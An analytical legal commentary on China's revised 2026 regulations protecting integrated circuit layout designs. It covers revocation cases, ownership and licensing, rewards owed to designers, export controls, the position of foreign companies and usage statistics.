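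In the CS3825C case, the challenger argued that the owner's December 2017 application was too late because the CS3815, a chip with substantially the same layout, had been in commercial use since July 2014. The panel found the two layouts clearly different. The challenger also argued that part of the chip was not an integrated circuit because some pixels at the edge of the sensor produced no signal. The panel replied that the definition applies to the chip as a whole.

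The challenger did better on originality. The panel found that one of the three parts the owner relied on was not original, because it was identical to the layout of another chip, the PAW3305, which the creator could have seen. The other two parts were clearly different from the PAW3305, and the panel held that designers who follow the same general principles can still produce different layouts. It left the registration in force.

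The owner's original application did not include one of the two successful parts, which the owner added during the infringement suit and the revocation case. The panel accepted the addition because the owner had not kept changing its position, but said that after the first proceedings an owner could only drop parts. CNIPA's draft guidelines would apply that limit earlier, from the declaration of originality.

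### *Tianwei*: revocation during a lawsuit

An accused company has a strong reason to seek revocation, so CNIPA may cancel a registration while a court is still hearing the owner's claim. The Supreme People's Court ruled on this situation in *Tianwei*, appeal No. 1313 of 2021.

Tianwei sued two companies over the AiP1637, a chip that drives LED digits and scans a keypad. China IP Law Update reports that Xintiansheng sold products it had bought from the other defendant, Zhongwei Aixin. During the first trial, the defence asked CNIPA to revoke Tianwei's registration, and CNIPA did so on 18 February 2021. The trial court then dismissed the suit because Tianwei no longer had a right to base it on.

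Tianwei had gone to court to overturn the revocation, and argued on appeal that the trial court should have suspended the infringement suit until that case ended. The rule that lets courts dismiss such suits mentions only patents. AFD China's *China's Supreme People's Court Clarifies Rules* (2022) sets out why the Supreme People's Court upheld the dismissal:

- Tianwei's right was uncertain, and if the revocation stood, the right would never have existed.
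- A suspended suit could remain unresolved for a long time.
- Layout disputes are also intellectual property disputes, so courts may follow the patent rule.
- Tianwei could sue again if it got its registration back, so dismissal would not seriously harm it.

The last reason is optimistic. An owner who wins back its registration has to start a new suit, perhaps years later, and the copier may have sold chips the whole time. In a patent case that Li and Pang describe, CNIPA invalidated the patent in January 2018, and the first court to review the case upheld CNIPA's decision only in July 2020. The losing side could then appeal to the Supreme People's Court, where administrative appeals took an average of 215 days in 2022 (Supreme People's Court, 2023). A layout case that took this long would use up about three years of a right that lasts at most ten.

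The court in *Tianwei* already assumed that revocation is retroactive, and Article 31 now puts this in the Regulations. But the Regulations have no equivalent of Article 47 of the Patent Law, which generally lets a patent owner keep money collected under a judgment before the patent was invalidated. A copier that paid several million yuan in damages in 2028 and got the registration revoked in 2029 could therefore argue for a refund.

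### An identical layout with an earlier date

Appeal No. 472 of 2022 began with what looked like a simple challenge. AFD China's *The Principle Of Good Faith Must Be Adhered To* (2025) calls the owner Company A and its layout M. The challenger pointed to an identical layout, N, registered by Company B. The two applications contained these dates:

| | Layout M (Company A) | Layout N (Company B) |
|---|---|---|
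| Reported completion | 22 January 2009 | 6 August 2008 |
| Reported first commercial exploitation | 3 May 2009 | 5 January 2009 |
| Application | 23 October 2009 | 2 February 2010 |

The challenger argued that N was a conventional design by the time Company A completed M. CNIPA revoked the registration of M, and Company A sued.

Company A showed that Company B was founded on 20 November 2009, more than ten months after it had supposedly begun to exploit N. Company B also stated that it had done no layout work before then. The trial court therefore disregarded N's reported dates and treated N as completed on its application date. That made N later than M, so the court overturned the revocation.

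CNIPA and the challenger appealed and won. The Supreme People's Court found that Companies A and B were affiliates that had colluded to register the same layout twice, using false declarations. CNIPA does not verify these dates, so the register depends on applicants to report them honestly. The court thought the deception also made M's dates unreliable, and that Company A had to bear the consequences. It left CNIPA to decide whether to revoke N as well.

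The trial court had the better argument on originality alone. Company B's false dates do not show that M was conventional when Company A completed it. The appeal judgment makes more sense as a penalty, under which a company that helps an affiliate deceive the registry loses the benefit of the doubt about its own filing. This gives companies a good reason to report dates honestly, although they can also lose the registration of a layout that was original.

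Article 20 now offers a more direct way to challenge N, because it forbids falsification in an application. It less clearly applies to M, since Company A might have told the truth in its own application. A challenger would probably still need the reasoning from this case.

### Good faith, abuse and monopoly

Article 9 requires good faith from anyone who applies for a registration or exercises the right. It also forbids owners to abuse the right in ways that harm national interests, public interests or other people's lawful rights. Li Shunde expects the duty of good faith, together with the declaration of originality and punitive damages, to discourage abusive lawsuits. But Article 9 itself sets no penalty, and Article 30 does not list a breach of it as a ground for revocation.

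Its effect will therefore depend on how courts apply it. Two recent Supreme People's Court rulings, translated by The National Law Review, suggest how they might do so. In one, the court refused to protect a patent owner that put its technology into an industry standard without disclosing the patent, then sued a company that had innocently followed the standard.

Under the other ruling, victims of malicious intellectual property suits can recover their reasonable legal expenses and the profit they lost by giving up business to avoid legal risk. If the plaintiff got the victim's money frozen, the victim can also claim the difference between interest at the lending rate and interest on an ordinary bank deposit. With rates of 3 per cent and 0.1 per cent, for example, a company whose 10 million yuan was frozen for a year could claim 290,000 yuan.

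The Hefei company would be an obvious target of such a claim, because it knew the layout was not its own. An owner who honestly but wrongly believed its layout was original should be safe from such a claim, even if CNIPA revokes the registration.

Under the second paragraph of Article 9, the Anti-Monopoly Law applies when an owner's abuse restricts competition and amounts to monopoly conduct. Merely owning a registration is not monopoly conduct. A patent ruling in the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院知识产权法庭裁判要旨摘要（2022）* (Summary of Judgments of the Intellectual Property Tribunal, 2022) may help show what is. The court held that a settlement can be an illegal agreement between competitors if it has little to do with the patent and its real purpose is to divide markets, limit output or fix prices. Two chip makers who settled a layout dispute by dividing customers between them would run the same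 risk. A finding of monopoly conduct can also lead CNIPA to grant a compulsory licence.

### Should the infringement court consider validity?

Cui Guobin argues that courts hearing infringement suits should presume a layout registration valid and decide only whether the defendant infringed it. In a patent suit, the defendant has to ask CNIPA to invalidate the patent in a separate procedure, and Cui considers the new revocation procedure for layouts very similar.

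There are good reasons for this besides the comparison with patents. CNIPA's decision settles the matter for everyone, whereas two courts could disagree about the same layout. Under the 2001 Regulations, defendants had no right to a decision from CNIPA, so stopping them from raising the point in court would have been unfair. Article 30 largely removes that objection.

Under Cui's rule, a defendant could still raise the defences in Articles 37, 38 and 47, such as independent creation, because none of them depends on the registration being invalid.

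Under Article 44, copying part of a layout is unlawful only if that part is original, so a court must decide whether the part is original before it can find infringement. The CS3825C case shows why CNIPA cannot always decide this instead. One of the three parts was not original, but the registration survived because of the others. CNIPA's decision to leave the registration in force would not have helped a company that had copied only the unoriginal part. If the court then presumed that every part was original, the company would have to pay for copying something that anyone may use.

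The Supreme People's Court has not followed Cui's approach. In appeal No. 452 of 2025, it let judges examine a disputed registration within the infringement suit. The court decided that case under the old Regulations and could rule differently now that defendants can go to CNIPA, but the new text does not forbid defendants from challenging a registration in an infringement suit.

Cui's rule is easier to defend for flaws unrelated to the alleged copying, such as a declaration that omits the function of some other part of the chip. For originality and missed deadlines, a careful defendant will probably raise the flaw in court and also seek revocation. This means paying for two sets of proceedings, but a win in court protects the defendant from the present claim, and revocation would prevent the owner from suing again over the same registration.

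### Open challenges and delay

The strongest argument for letting anyone request revocation is that CNIPA checks so little before it registers a layout. Competitors know which layouts are standard in their field, and they can now challenge a bad registration before the owner sues. A small supplier that does not want to offend a large customer could ask someone else to file.

Challengers who file under other people's names can also cause trouble. Patent agencies may not request invalidation in their own names. In a case included in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Summary of IP Judgements for 2023* (2024), the court held that an agency breaks this rule if it files in another person's name, and that judges may refer the agency to the authorities. The layout Regulations do not limit repeated requests, so an accused company could arrange for several people to file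 one after another.

Each cancellation request costs the owner money. In patent cases, the Supreme People's Court generally does not let owners recover the cost of defending a patent at CNIPA as part of their expenses in the infringement suit. If courts apply this to layouts, an owner could win both cases and still bear the cost of defending the registration.

Settling with the challenger may not prevent cancellation either. In the patent case that Li and Pang describe, the challenger settled with the owner and withdrew its request, but CNIPA still invalidated all 58 of the patent's claims. Since CNIPA can revoke a layout registration on its own initiative, it could likewise proceed under Article 30 after a challenger withdraws.

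How much a revocation request to CNIPA delays a lawsuit depends mainly on the court, because the Regulations do not require judges to suspend the suit. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Summaries of 43 Legal Application Issues* (2023) describes a flexible approach in patent cases. If a patent's validity is in doubt, the court may continue the suit, suspend it or dismiss it, depending on how sound the patent looks. The court can also encourage the owner to waive its protection against having to pay refunds if the patent is invalidated, and the accused company to pay interest on any damages if the patent is upheld.

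Courts could use the same approach for layouts, as they did with the dismissal rule in *Tianwei*. This would work best if they kept examining originality themselves, because they could then reject a weak challenge without waiting for CNIPA. Under Cui's rule, judges would have more reason to wait, and a defendant would have more to gain from a late or hopeless request.

Registrations from before 15 October 2026 may be the easiest to challenge, because many of them have no declaration of originality and nothing exempts them from Article 24. Until CNIPA or a court rules on this, an accused company can object in a few lines that the declaration is missing, without having to compare chip designs.

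## Who may sell, license or borrow against a layout, and what are its designers owed?

The owner of the exclusive right in a layout can sell it, license it or pledge it as security for a loan. The engineer who drew the layout usually cannot, because Article 13 of the Regulations from China's State Council gives the right to the creator, and when a company directed the work, the creator is normally the company. In that case, the engineer never owns the right, and the company does not need a contract to obtain it.

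When two companies work together, they can decide by contract who owns the layout. If they create it jointly without clearly agreeing who will own it, Article 14 makes them co-owners. If one company pays the other to design it without a clear agreement on ownership, Article 15 gives the right to the company that designed it.

Suppose a washing-machine maker in Qingdao pays a design firm 6 million yuan for the layout of a motor-control chip. The contract sets the price and delivery date but doesn't say who owns the right to the layout, so the design firm owns it. The washing-machine maker can presumably still have the chip made, since both sides signed the contract for that purpose, but the design firm may license the same layout to a competitor. The washing-machine maker could have prevented this with a sentence in the contract giving it the right.

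### What co-owners may do alone

Co-owners may agree on any arrangement. If they have no agreement, Article 36 allows each of them to use the layout and to grant ordinary licences, which leave the owners free to license others. Anything else requires everyone's consent. This should include selling the right, granting an exclusive licence and pledging the right to a bank, so a single co-owner could block a loan that depends on the pledge.

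The article requires co-owners to share licence fees, but not the profits that one of them makes from using the layout. Suppose a university and a chip company in Nanjing co-own a layout. The company sells 10 million chips and keeps the whole profit. The university makes no chips, so it can earn money only from licences, and it has to share those fees with the company. But it can license the layout to the company's closest rival without asking. Both partners therefore have good reasons to negotiate before the work starts.

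Article 36 also does not specify how co-owners divide a fee, and it is unclear whether suing a copier counts as "exercising" the right. If suing does count, a co-owner on good terms with the copier could block the lawsuit.

### Sales, licences and pledges

Article 35 sets different formalities for each transaction.

A sale requires a written contract and takes effect only when CNIPA registers it. If a buyer pays on signing and the seller then signs a contract with someone else who registers first, the first buyer will probably have only a claim for its money. Sales to foreign buyers involve further procedures.

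A licence also requires a written contract, which the parties must file with CNIPA within three months of the contract taking effect. The Regulations set no penalty for missing the deadline. Under Article 35 only sales depend on registration, so an unfiled licence probably still binds the two parties. It is less certain whether it also binds a later buyer of the layout, so licensees have more reason than owners to file on time. Filing also helps owners, because it gives them dated evidence of the fee if a court has to calculate damages.

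To pledge a layout for a loan, the owner and the lender must apply together to CNIPA, which registers and announces the pledge. A careful lender will not pay out the loan until this is done.

### The new duty to reward designers

Article 16 requires a company that counts as a layout's creator to give qualifying staff "reasonable" rewards and remuneration. The December 2024 draft already included a duty to pay creators, as China IP Law Update noted. For details, the Regulations refer to the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国促进科技成果转化法（2015年修订）* (2015) (Law on Promoting the Transformation of Scientific and Technological Achievements). "Transformation" here means turning research results into products or income.

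Under Article 44 of that law, people who made important contributions to creating or transforming a result are entitled to a reward once the transformation has taken place. If the company never uses, sells or licenses a layout, its designers get no such reward. A manager who did no design work but found an important licensee might qualify.

An employer can set the form, amount and timing of the reward by agreement with its staff or in internal rules. It must listen to its technical staff before setting the rules, and it must publish them within the organisation. Cui describes setting the reward by agreement as freedom of contract, but the statute gives employers more room than that suggests, because internal rules don't need each designer's consent.

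If the employer has neither rules nor an agreement, Article 45 sets these minimum rewards:

- **Sale or licence:** 50 per cent of the net income.
- **Investment:** 50 per cent of the shares that the employer receives for contributing the result to another business.
- **Own use:** 5 per cent of the operating profit from using the result, every year for three to five years after production successfully begins.

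Two English sources could mislead a company about the last of these. CSET's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Conversion* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, mistakenly gives the share of operating profit as 50 per cent. The Chinese text says 5 per cent (百分之五), as does Cui's commentary. China IP Law Update's account of the official commentary on Article 16 mentions only the two 50 per cent rules, so it omits the rule that a company mostly selling its own chips is most likely to need.

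### What the defaults would cost

Suppose the Suzhou company that designed the power-management chip has no reward rules. It licenses the layout to another manufacturer for a single payment of 4 million yuan and spends 400,000 yuan on lawyers and other deal costs. Its net income is 3.6 million yuan, so it owes its staff at least 1.8 million.

The statute does not define net income. If the company could also deduct 3 million yuan spent on developing the layout, only 600,000 yuan would remain, and the minimum reward would fall to 300,000 yuan.

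Now suppose the company keeps the layout to itself and sells 10 million chips a year at an operating profit of 0.40 yuan each.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual operating profit: 10 million × 0.40 yuan | 4 million yuan |
| Minimum annual reward: 5 per cent | 200,000 yuan |
| Total over three years | 600,000 yuan |
| Total over five years | 1 million yuan |

The law does not specify who chooses between three and five years, and most employers will presumably choose three. The company could also argue that some of the profit comes from the chip's software or its sales staff rather than the layout. The reward would be 2 million yuan a year using CSET's mistaken figure.

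Under the defaults, an employer without its own rules therefore owes its designers half the net income from a licence but only a twentieth of the profit from its own chips. This is strange for a law meant to spread technology, because it makes licensing the more expensive choice.

The investment rule could hurt a start-up the most. If a start-up contributes its only layout to a joint venture in return for 20 per cent of the shares, its staff can claim at least half of those shares, or 10 per cent of the venture. Investors who buy shares in the start-up itself should not trigger these rules, because the start-up keeps the layout.

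### Do the defaults apply to private companies?

The text of the law suggests that its minimum rewards apply to layouts produced at private organisations. Article 2 defines work-related results as those that people produce for research institutes, universities, enterprises and other employers, or mainly with those employers' resources. Article 45 applies the minimum rewards to any organisation that produced such a result, with no exemption for private ones. Layouts should qualify as such results. *职务发明制度研究* (Study on the Employee Invention System, 2012), prepared by a research group for the patent office, included layouts among work-related technical results in the broad sense.

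The best argument against this reading comes from rules that China's State Council issued in 2016 to implement the law. These apply the 50 per cent minimums to state-established institutes and universities, and require at least half of the reward to go to the main contributors. They only encourage companies to set up incentive schemes, such as stock options or a share of a project's income. A private employer could argue that the government did not intend the percentages to apply to companies like it.

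That argument is probably too weak to rely on. The 2016 rules do not exempt companies from Article 45, and implementing rules could hardly repeal part of a statute. The two texts are also consistent without an exemption. Companies may agree to go below the percentages but state-established institutes and universities may not, which would explain why the 2016 rules repeat the percentages only for those institutes and universities. Cui applies the defaults to layouts without distinguishing between private and state employers.

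A private company faces a large risk but can easily avoid it by consulting its engineers, adopting rules that pay, for example, 3 per cent of net licence income, and publishing them internally. In the Suzhou example, this would reduce the minimum from 1.8 million yuan to 108,000. A token reward of 100 yuan would be harder to defend, because Article 16 of the Regulations still requires the reward to be reasonable. Small companies that have never thought about the subject are most at risk.

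National law is unlikely to change soon, since the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan does not list a revision of the transformation law. Local rules may be more generous. Shanghai's revised regulations on transforming research results took effect on 1 December 2026, and a technology-transfer adviser told the news outlet Yicai (2026) that they include a 70 per cent incentive. The adviser mentioned it alongside measures for state-owned companies, so it is unclear whether a private chip maker in Shanghai must pay its designers more than one in Suzhou must.

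The Regulations and the transformation law also define employees' work differently. Suppose an engineer designs a layout at weekends, without being asked to, using the employer's software and computers. Under the Regulations, the engineer has a good claim to be the creator, because the company did not direct the work. Under the transformation law, the layout may still be a work-related result if it was made mainly with the employer's resources, and employees may not transfer such results without permission. The engineer could therefore own the layout but need the employer's consent to sell it.

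### What a lender needs to know

The transformation law encourages banks to lend against intellectual property, but a bank still has to decide what a layout is worth. For a registered layout, it would need to know at least the following:

- who owns the right, including any co-owners and any outside firm that designed the layout;
- which parts are original, and whether they could survive a revocation request;
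- how many years of protection remain;
- what the layout earns, and which licences already exist;
- what the owner owes its designers.

The declaration of originality should make the second point cheaper to check, as Li Shunde expects, but a bank making a large loan would still want an independent expert to test the owner's claims.

Suppose a layout brings in 2 million yuan a year in licence fees after costs and has six years of protection left. A lender that discounts future income at 15 per cent a year would value those fees at about 7.6 million yuan today, or about 4.6 million if only three years of protection were left.

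The lender might also put the chance of CNIPA revoking the registration at one in four. If revocation would make the layout worthless from the start, this reduces the six-year value to about 5.7 million yuan. If the owner also has no reward rules, its staff can claim half the fees, which leaves about 2.8 million. The owner could therefore double the value of its security by adopting rules that pay only a small share, provided it adopts them before any claim arises.

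Many layouts earn no licence fees and are valuable because they keep copies of the owner's chips off the market. These layouts make poor security, because much of that value disappears if the owner goes out of business. A buyer would need the design files and a suitable factory to continue production, and a pledge of the exclusive right does not by itself give the lender the files. Under Article 18, a company's layouts also lose their protection if it closes and no other organisation takes over its rights and obligations, so a lender who waits until the end of a liquidation may have nothing left to sell.

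### Licences against the owner's will

An owner who refuses to license a layout is usually entitled to do so. Under Article 39, CNIPA may grant a non-voluntary licence, meaning one without the owner's consent, only in these situations:

- a national emergency or other extraordinary circumstances;
- a public-interest purpose;
- a court or competition authority has found that the owner engaged in monopoly conduct, and a licence is needed as a remedy.

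Under Article 40, a "public interest" licence may cover only non-commercial use for public purposes, unless it is a remedy for monopoly conduct. A manufacturer therefore cannot obtain one merely because its chips would be cheaper than the owner's.

If hospitals ran short of ventilators during an epidemic because the owner of a control chip's layout could not make enough chips, CNIPA could allow another factory to make them for public hospitals. It is less clear whether the factory could earn a profit, because the Regulations do not define non-commercial use. If any payment above cost made the use commercial, few factories would volunteer. It would be sensible to judge the use by what the chips are for rather than by whether the factory gets paid.

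A licence that remedies monopoly conduct can go further. If two chip makers illegally divided their customers between them, CNIPA could license a third company to sell competing chips on the open market.

Article 7 of the transformation law appears to give the state a wider power. The state may license others to use research results when national security, national interests or major public interests require it. But it must do so "in accordance with law", which for layouts most likely means following the Regulations' procedure, including the limit on commercial use.

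CNIPA must set the scope and duration of each non-voluntary licence according to the reason for granting it. The licensee gets no exclusive right and cannot let anyone else use the layout. Once that reason no longer exists and will not recur, the owner can ask CNIPA to end the licence.

The licensee must pay a reasonable fee, which the two sides negotiate. If they cannot agree, CNIPA sets it, and either side can challenge the amount in court. Article 43 also allows the owner to challenge the decision to grant the licence, but it gives no such right to a company whose request CNIPA has refused.

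## What do the rules mean for foreign chip companies?

A foreign company can register a layout in China on almost the same terms as a Chinese one. Article 4 of the Regulations from China's State Council gives a foreign creator two ways to qualify:

- The first commercial exploitation of the layout takes place in China.
- The creator's country has an agreement with China on layout protection, or is party with China to an international treaty on it.

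Nearly every country that designs chips belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as does China, so companies from those countries qualify under the second rule. The first rule matters mainly to companies from outside the WTO. An Iranian designer, for example, would have to launch its chip in China before selling it anywhere else. It should also keep proof of that first sale, since CNIPA must revoke the registration of a layout that did not qualify.

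### The Washington Treaty and TRIPS

The second rule would have no effect if it depended on the Washington Treaty of 1989, the only treaty devoted to chip layouts, because that treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, and WIPO's *Washington Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* lists only three states that have ratified or joined it: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Egypt and Saint Lucia. WIPO's *Treaty on Intellectual Property in Respect of Integrated Circuits* (2020) lists China among eight signatories, but China never ratified the treaty. The United States hosted the treaty conference but did not sign.

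The WTO's TRIPS agreement does bind China, which joined the organisation in December 2001, ten weeks after its first layout rules took effect. TRIPS covers layouts in four articles:

- Article 35 makes WTO members apply most of the Washington Treaty's substantive rules, whether or not they joined that treaty.
- Article 36 requires them to prohibit unauthorised commercial exploitation, including imports of products that contain a copied chip.
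- Article 37 protects innocent buyers, much as Article 47 of the Chinese Regulations does.
- Article 38 sets the 10-year minimum term, two years more than the Washington Treaty required.

China's own rules on these subjects follow TRIPS closely. The two agreements bind its main trading partners as follows.

| | Washington Treaty | TRIPS |
|---|---|---|
| China | Signed, not ratified | Bound |
| United States | Not signed | Bound |
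| European Union, Japan, South Korea | Not signed | Bound |
| India | Signed, not ratified | Bound |

Few governments have a reason to revive the older treaty. The UK government's *Washington Treaty* (2016), a reply to a public information request, says that Britain had no plans to join and already had to protect chip layouts as a WTO member.

National treatment is the most important rule that TRIPS takes from the Washington Treaty. In WIPO's text of the treaty, Article 5 requires each member to treat people from other members as it treats its own nationals. The same applies to companies with a "real and effective establishment" in another member for creating layouts or making chips. A US company in a Chinese court would still rely on Article 4 of the Regulations, because only governments can bring complaints under WTO rules.

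### Filing from abroad

Article 5 of the Regulations requires a foreign company with no place of business in China to file through a Chinese patent agency, which must keep undisclosed parts of the layout confidential. A foreign parent with a subsidiary in Shanghai probably still needs an agency if it files in its own name, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person. The article also covers "other layout matters", which should include a foreign competitor's request to revoke someone else's registration.

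The two-year filing period is a greater danger, because a sale outside China also starts it. Registration in another country does not help. The US Copyright Office registers layouts as "mask works", for example, but its certificate gives the owner no rights in China. American law also allows two years from the first commercial exploitation to register, so it makes sense for a company to prepare both applications together.

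The applicant must also give a Chinese government agency clear drawings of the original parts. Other state bodies can consult these drawings when their duties require it. This disclosure matters most for an unreleased chip, because nobody can yet recover its layout with a microscope. A US company should check American export law before it sends the drawings, because the detailed layout of an advanced processor may be controlled technology.

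### A US chip on sale since 2023

Suppose a company in Austin began selling a motor-driver chip in the United States on 6 March 2023 and never registered its layout in China. The filing period ended on 6 March 2025, more than 19 months before the 2026 Regulations took effect. CNIPA can no longer register the layout, whatever the reason for the delay.

A factory in Dongguan can therefore photograph the chip, make exact copies and sell them in China without infringing a layout right.

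The Austin company may have other claims, depending on how the factory obtained the design.

| What the factory did | Claim that may remain | What the Austin company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a patented circuit, by any method | Patent infringement | A Chinese patent that is still in force |
| Obtained the layout file from an employee, foundry or contractor | Trade secret | Proof that it kept the file confidential and that the factory obtained it improperly |
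| Copied the software stored in the chip | Copyright | Proof that it owns the code |

A Chinese patent would be the most useful of these because it also covers a chip with a completely different layout. But a company that applied only in the United States has no Chinese patent, and it is almost certainly too late to get one. An applicant normally has 12 months from its first filing to apply in China and keep the original filing date. After that, its own published application and its chips on the market count against the invention's novelty.

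The trade secret claim fails if the factory worked only from chips it bought. If the factory also wrote its own software and no Chinese patent exists, the Austin company has no obvious intellectual property claim in China over the copying. The company may still be able to keep the copies out of the United States. If it registered the mask work there in time, it can ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports.

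If the Dongguan factory registers the layout as its own, the Austin company can seek to have the registration revoked, as the Hefei company's rival could. But revocation would not give the Austin company a right to stop the factory's sales.

If the Austin company releases a redesigned chip in 2027, it gets a new two-year period to register that layout. It should put the newly drawn parts first in its declaration of originality, because a copier will argue that anything carried over from the old chip went on sale in 2023. In the CS3825C case, CNIPA rejected a similar argument because the earlier chip's layout was clearly different. A redesign that reuses most of the old blocks would be much harder to defend.

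### Selling a Chinese layout to a foreigner

Article 35 leaves the procedures for transferring a layout right from a Chinese owner to a foreigner to other, unnamed laws and state rules. The main ones are China's technology export rules, which divide technology into three classes. Companies may not export prohibited technology, need a licence to export restricted technology, and need only register the contract to export the rest. Under trial measures that the State Council's General Office issued in 2018, officials also review layout rights before they are transferred abroad, considering national security and China's ability to innovate in core technologies.

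These rules affect foreign groups as well as Chinese sellers, because a subsidiary incorporated in China is a Chinese legal person whoever owns its shares. If a Dutch group's Shanghai subsidiary directs the design of a chip, for example, the subsidiary owns the layout right. Moving that right to the Dutch parent is a transfer to a foreigner, even if no money leaves the group.

The group could instead commission the design from its subsidiary under a contract that gives the parent the layout right from the start, so the right would not need to be transferred. But the subsidiary would still have to send the design files to the Netherlands, and that alone might count as a technology export.

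### Do the October 2026 export controls cover chip design?

China has proposed restricting exports of design technologies for some advanced chips. On 16 October 2026, the day after the layout Regulations took effect, 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce, published a draft with the Ministry of Science and Technology that would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the restricted class would include design technologies for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips and for 3-dimensional flash memory. A 2.5-dimensional chip places several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base, while a 3-dimensional one stacks them.

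Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft covers design technologies for some AI processors and memory chips. 荣 (2026) points out in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World) that none of these technologies is in the prohibited class. Companies could therefore still export them with a licence.

Exporters must already register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any technology on the draft list, and this duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The ministry's announcement expressly includes transfers of intellectual property, licences for use abroad, and deals that put the technology's Chinese owner under foreign control. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The exporter must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology,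 its intended use and the expected price.

These duties cover more than Article 35 of the layout Regulations, whose sentence on foreigners mentions only transfers. If the Dutch group's Shanghai subsidiary designs a 3-dimensional AI chip, it must register with the ministry even if it keeps its layout right and only licenses the design to its parent. Once the final catalogue applies, the subsidiary would probably also need an export licence. A layout for an ordinary motor-control chip does not appear to be on the list.

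The draft controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, according to the ministry's statement reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) (Two Ministries Propose to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies), so a foreign customer can still buy the finished chips. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that a Chinese company would get an automatic licence to send its design to a foreign foundry for manufacture.

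Technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means is also exempt. A seller seems to have a weak case for claiming that design technology is public just because anyone can buy the chip and photograph its layout. Design technology includes knowledge that no one can recover with a microscope, such as why the engineers chose the layout and how they tested it.

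The ministry denies that the catalogue targets any country, but its choice of technologies gives some idea of what it wants to keep in China. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery manufacturing technologies, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in them. China does not lead in chip design as a whole, but stacking several pieces of silicon helps designers get more performance from older manufacturing processes. This makes the technique especially valuable to companies that cannot buy the newest equipment.

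### Measures against countries that discriminate

Article 53 allows China to take "corresponding measures" against a country or region that discriminates against it in layout protection through bans, restrictions or similar measures. A foreign law that barred Chinese companies from registering layouts would clearly qualify. On an ordinary reading, US limits on selling processors or factory equipment to China would fall outside the article, because they concern trade in goods and technology, not layout protection.

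The article does not specify what China may do in return. The most obvious response would be to refuse registrations from the country concerned, or to stop that country's companies from enforcing their existing registrations. Doing either to a WTO member could breach national treatment, unless China first won a WTO case or successfully invoked the security exception in TRIPS.

If Beijing wanted to punish foreign chip companies for US policy, it would have better tools than Article 53, which adds little to its existing powers. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) describes a State Council decree on supply-chain security issued earlier that year. The decree allows trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions against foreign entities that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies or substantially harm them through discriminatory measures.

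### How should foreign companies read Beijing's aims?

USITO broadly treats the revision as a change to how layout rights are protected and enforced. It found no new hidden barriers in the decree, which carries some weight because its American members would have good reason to complain about them. The text supports this finding. Apart from the rules on eligibility, patent agencies and transfers abroad, the Regulations treat foreign and Chinese owners alike, and foreign owners can claim the same multiplied damages.

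Others emphasise the benefit to Chinese industry. eSecurity Planet's *China Tightens Chip Design Rules, Raises Bar for IP Protection* (2026) interprets the rules as a sign that Beijing increasingly sees domestic chip technology as a strategic asset. Wolters Kluwer calls the revision "an exemplary update" and presents it as a model for Brazil, which enacted its own layout law in the same statute as its industrial incentives.

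These two readings are compatible. A government can adopt a neutral rule because it expects its own companies to use it most. The United States did much the same in 1984, when Congress wanted to protect American chip makers. Its law was less open to foreigners than China's is now, because it protected many foreign layouts only if the owner's country offered Americans similar protection. In China, domestic companies have a practical advantage because they are more likely to know about the filing deadline and to have staff who deal with CNIPA. Foreign companies can remove most of that advantage by filing on time.

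The most worrying possibility for foreign sellers is that the rules will expose them to more lawsuits. eSecurity Planet warns that stronger enforcement may increase legal risks for companies operating across borders. In *China Revises Integrated Circuit Layout Design Protection Regulations to Boost Tech Innovation* (2026), SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, sees both "clearer legal certainty and higher compliance hurdles" for European companies.

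Suppose a South Korean company imports sensor chips into China, and a Chinese competitor claims that one block in the chips matches the competitor's registered layout. If the Korean company's engineers created the block themselves, the company has a complete defence, but it must prove they did so with design files that are in Korea and probably need translating into Chinese.

Under the 2026 Regulations, the Korean company could have to pay more if it loses such a suit, but it can also defend itself more easily because it can now demand that CNIPA review the competitor's registration. Chinese owners could already sue importers under the old rules, so the main new danger is the damages multiplier, which applies only to wilful and serious copying. An honest importer has gained more from the revision than it has lost, provided that CNIPA and the courts treat it like a Chinese company.

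There is very little evidence on whether foreign companies use China's layout-design right. CNIPA's published answers about the revision, and the expert commentaries published with them, contain no figures on foreign registrations or foreign parties in layout disputes. In the leading judgments, most of the named parties, including HiTrend, Renergy and Tianwei, are Chinese companies suing one another. This could mean that foreign companies rarely use the right, but it could also mean that they settle early or prefer to sue over patents. Even a published success rate would be hard to interpret, since companies that have to litigate abroad tend to bring only their strongest cases.

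## How much has this kind of right been used, and does it deter copying?

Companies in China register thousands of chip layouts every year but rarely go to court over them. CNIPA received 11,482 applications and issued 10,302 certificates in 2025, according to its *Table 10 Statistics on Registration of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuit* (2026). That year, the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal received three new civil appeals nationwide about layouts.

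The table shows CNIPA's figures alongside the tribunal's, which begin in 2019, when the tribunal opened. The counts of foreign applications come from CNIPA's 2020 and 2025 yearbooks. The court figures come from the Supreme People's Court's report on 2022 and from China IP Law Update's *China's Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Case Statistics* (2026). The court figures for 2019–2021 and 2023–2024 are differences between published totals.

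| Period | Applications | Foreign applications | Certificates | New civil appeals | New administrative appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 11,117 | 1,006 | 10,089 | – | – |
| 2015–2018 | 12,077 | 346 | 10,439 | – | – |
| 2019–2021 | 43,047 | 253 | 31,428 | 8 | 0 |
| 2022 | 14,403 | 60 | 9,106 | 6 | 2 |
| 2023–2024 | 24,009 | 119 | 21,924 | 3 | 1 |
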